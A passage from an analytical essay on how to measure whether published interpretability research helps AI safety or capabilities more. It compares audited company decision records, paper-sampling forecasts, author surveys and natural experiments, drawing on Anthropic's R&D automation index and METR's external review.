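A company could reduce this uncertainty by recording its reasons when it changes the training recipe of a main model or deploys a monitor or safeguard. For each decision, the engineer responsible would note the measured effect, the findings that led to the change, and the best alternative the team had. An outside auditor would then choose records at random, read the messages around each decision and interview the people involved. If a company made 2,000 such decisions a year and each record took ten minutes, its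 engineers would spend about 330 hours on them, which would cost very little compared with a training run.

The timing matters because engineers asked a year later will probably name whichever source has since become famous. Chan and colleagues want companies to survey staff at every high-stakes decision about research priorities, training or deployment, to find out how much AI was involved. Companies could add a question about interpretability to that survey.

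Anthropic has already classified its internal work on this scale. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy.

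By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at this level the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic also classified its use of computing power by purpose, and found that about 6% of what it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work. The same hierarchy could include a second rating of which interpretability findings each kind of work relies on.

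Anthropic's own models made the ratings, though, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk. This problem would be worse for an index of interpretability uses. Interpretability probably informs a small minority of tasks, so, as with citations, the labeller's mistakes could outnumber the true cases, and the auditor would have to check a sample by hand.

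AI agents make complete records easier to keep. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, and that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, and Raj reports that every action they took passed through a monitor. But an agent may have absorbed an idea from thousands of papers in its training data and be unable to name any of them, so companies' records of where ideas came from could get worse even as their records of what agents did improve.

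The audit has a precedent in METR's review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on it for about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Such an auditor can disagree with the company. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it covered was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

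The agreement let Anthropic remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that revealing what drove the speed-up was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

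His reason applies fully to capability uses of interpretability and much less to safety uses, so redaction would bring the usual disclosure bias back into an audit meant to remove it. It would be better for the auditor and the company to agree beforehand on a few totals that the auditor may publish regardless of the results. These could include the number of decisions sampled, how many relied on an interpretability finding, how those divided between safety and capabilities, and how often the team had a good alternative. Such totals reveal nothing about how to build a model. If a company thought even these were too revealing, it could report them confidentially to a government that publishes only industry-wide figures, as Chan and colleagues suggest for other sensitive measurements.

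An auditor also needs independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access to models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Those evaluators could sample the records.

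### Following a random sample of papers

Case studies can't show how many findings went unused. Researchers could estimate this by listing a year's interpretability papers, forum posts and company blog posts, drawing several hundred at random, and tracking whether the findings in each were later used.

Before any of the findings had been used, a group of forecasters would estimate each one's chance of a documented safety use and of a documented capability use within three years. The organisers would keep the forecasts sealed, because a public list of the findings most likely to improve AI systems would help people trying to improve them. After one, three and five years, the organisers would search for uses and score the forecasts. If five forecasters each spent 20 minutes on each of 600 findings, the forecasts would take 1,000 hours in total. The searches would take longer, though language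 models could do the first pass.

A university group could run this study without any company's permission. It would measure adoption rates, which nobody has now, and test whether people can recognise work with high capability potential in advance, which Hobbhahn and Chan's advice on publishing assumes they can.

Suppose that 3 of the 600 findings each lead to a large capability gain, and that the forecasters had marked 30 as risky. If two of the three were among those 30, delaying the marked findings for review before publication would have held back 5% of the research and two thirds of the large gains. If none were, it would have held back 30 findings and none of the large gains. Three cases are far too few to measure the forecasters' skill, so the researchers would have to repeat the exercise with several years' papers.

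The researchers would record findings with only private uses as unused, which makes both kinds of gain look rarer than they are.

The answers would also arrive late. Suppose a research community decides once a year for ten years whether to publish, and a study adds 0.20 to the value of each later decision. A study that takes one year is then worth 1.8, and one that takes five years is worth 1.0. Researchers could start faster by sampling papers from 2020 to 2023 and tracing their uses now. This would measure adoption rates immediately, but it would not fairly test whether people can predict how papers will be used, because anyone who follows the field already knows, for example, how induction heads were used.

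### Asking authors what they would have done

The easiest way to learn about the counterfactual share is to ask the people who used a finding. Teplitskiy and colleagues came close when they asked researchers whether a paper would have been very similar without a given reference. A more precise survey would go to researchers soon after they published a paper that used an interpretability finding as a method. It would ask what they would have tried instead, how many months they would have lost, and who else was working on the same thing. Each co-author would answer separately. A thousand responses at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours in total, and any academic could organise the survey.

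Such answers describe only one team, but an accurate one gives an upper limit on the delay for the whole field. If the team would have reached the same technique six months later without the finding, the world would have had it at most six months later, and sooner if a rival was ahead. With a useful life of five years, as before, a six-month delay means a counterfactual share of at most 0.1. In the invented example, the share had to stay below 0.2, so this answer would be enough to show that the finding did good on balance.

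But people are bad at judging how they would have done without something. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed afterwards that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Anthropic used a survey of its staff as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

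More recent figures from Anthropic show how much individuals' estimates of their own productivity can differ from AI's effect on a whole company. Staff who used its most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic's benchmark scores, however, were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both numbers could be right, since a programmer who finishes work 12 times as fast may then have to wait for computing power. But the first number would greatly overstate how much AI had sped up the company, and an author's answer about a cited finding needs the same caution.

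Researchers who ask authors how long they would have been delayed without a finding could check the authors' accuracy by including findings for which the answer is roughly known. If two groups published the same discovery a month apart, the absence of the first group would have delayed anyone who used it by at most about a month. Authors who say they would have lost a year are overrating the finding, and researchers could use the size of that error to adjust the other answers.

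### Natural experiments

Economists estimate the counterfactual effects of scientific discoveries by looking for cases where something close to chance decided who got access and when. No such study of interpretability seems to exist, but two methods would transfer well.

One method uses delays in access, as Heidi Williams did in a 2013 study of the human genome in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The private company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted the use of its data for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Other genes were free to use from the start. Williams compared the two groups, and also followed individual genes as they became free. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development, such as diagnostic tests, by about 20 to 30%, and that the gap persisted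 after the restrictions ended.

A study of how publication delays affect interpretability research would count safety uses and capability uses separately. If delay reduced safety uses by 30% and capability uses by 10%, secrecy would be a bad way to protect safety research. The reverse would support the closed sharing that Soares proposed. Google DeepMind's reported six-month holds on some papers may already provide the material for this study, but only the company can supply the dates when each paper was ready and when it appeared.

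The company probably delays the papers it expects to matter most, so a delayed paper might be used more than one published promptly, despite the delay. The fairest comparison would be between borderline papers, which reviewers could have either delayed or released promptly, or between papers published just before and just after the policy changed.

Secrecy can also shift research to other fields. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, and it lifted nearly all the orders in 1945. Daniel Gross found that the policy kept sensitive technology out of public view but also impeded later inventions building on it, and that the affected firms shifted their patenting to other fields for at least 15 years. A study that counted only the uses of the delayed findings would miss such a shift.

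The other method uses simultaneous discoveries, which Michaël Bikard calls idea twins. He found several hundred by searching for pairs of papers that later papers regularly cite together for the same result. For interpretability, the time between the twins' dates would show how far behind the second team was, which is needed to calculate the counterfactual share. Possible twins include activation additions and inference-time intervention, and the shift that appeared in both H3 and RWKV-4.

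Twin discoveries make findings look more replaceable than they are, because a discovery has a twin only if someone else was close to making it. Those made furthest ahead of other teams are left out. Twins also miss some races, because a team that learns another group has published may abandon work that would have succeeded a year later, leaving no second paper whose date can be compared. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein partly avoided this second problem by studying structural biology, where scientists deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so races are visible even when the losing team never writes a paper. They estimated that the losers who did publish received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. AI researchers have no such database, but the dated logs of a company's experiments would serve the same purpose.

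The measurement would mainly require one or two economists' time for a year or two. They could already date many twins using only preprints and code repositories.

### Which design for which unknown

A study design is more useful if it measures an unknown that could still change the decision to publish. Suppose a finding has one safety use ($q = 0.5$, $s = 4$) and one capability use ($q = 0.2$, $k = 10$). With an exchange rate of 1, its expected net effect is 2 − 2 = 0. The table varies one unknown at a time between two equally likely values and shows how much measuring it perfectly would add to the expected value of the decision. All the values are invented.

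| Unknown | Possible values | Net effect in each case | Value of knowing | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption: number of safety uses | 0 or 2 | −2 or +2 | 1.00 | Company records |
| Counterfactual share of the capability gain | 0.1 or 0.3 | +1 or −1 | 0.50 | Natural experiments |
| Size of the safety gain | 3 or 5 | −0.5 or +0.5 | 0.25 | Team trials |
| Size of the capability gain | 8 or 12 | +0.4 or −0.4 | 0.20 | Team trials |
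| Exchange rate | 0.5 or 1.5 | +1 or −1 | 0.50 | None |

Other ranges would change the order, but these are plausible. Nobody outside the companies can say whether a published safety technique has no uses or several, whereas a good trial could probably narrow the estimated size of a gain to roughly the ranges shown.

Company records with an outside audit would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. They would measure adoption directly, provide evidence on the size of gains from the companies' own test runs, and partly show the counterfactual share by recording the alternatives each team had. Natural experiments come second, because the counterfactual share often determines the sign of the result and currently has the least evidence. They are also the most valuable design that outsiders can run without a company's help, at least in the version that uses twins. Team trials come third. They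 would give the cleanest numbers, but only for one finding at a time and on tasks chosen for the trial.

The random sample of papers ranks fourth because it would measure only public adoption and take years, though it is the only measurement that would test whether people can foresee which findings are dangerous. Asking authors questions ranks last. Their answers would help estimate the counterfactual share but would need checking against twin discoveries. Asking takes so little effort that researchers should probably do it first anyway.

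None of the five measurements supplies the exchange rate, which is the number of units of safety gain needed to offset one unit of capability gain. Suppose all five succeeded, and everyone agreed that the finding in the table produces 2 units of safety gain and 2 of capability gain after allowing for what would have happened anyway. A person with an exchange rate of 0.5 would count the finding as +1 and a person with a rate of 1.5 would count it as −1, even though they agreed on the facts. For someone whose rate is 20 or 0.05, a measurement that moves the break-even rate from 1 to 2 has no value because it changes no decision.

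Rare large effects need a different kind of record from ordinary effects, one that lists every decision with its measured effect. Suppose that two of a company's 2,000 decisions account for most of the effect of interpretability on its models. An auditor who reads 100 records at random has a 90% chance of missing both. If the records include measured effects, the auditor can read the 50 with the largest effects and choose another 50 at random to check whether engineers understated any effects.

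This works only if the records include every decision. To check, the auditor can list how the finished model's design, data and safeguards differ from its predecessor's, and ask for the record of the decision behind each difference.
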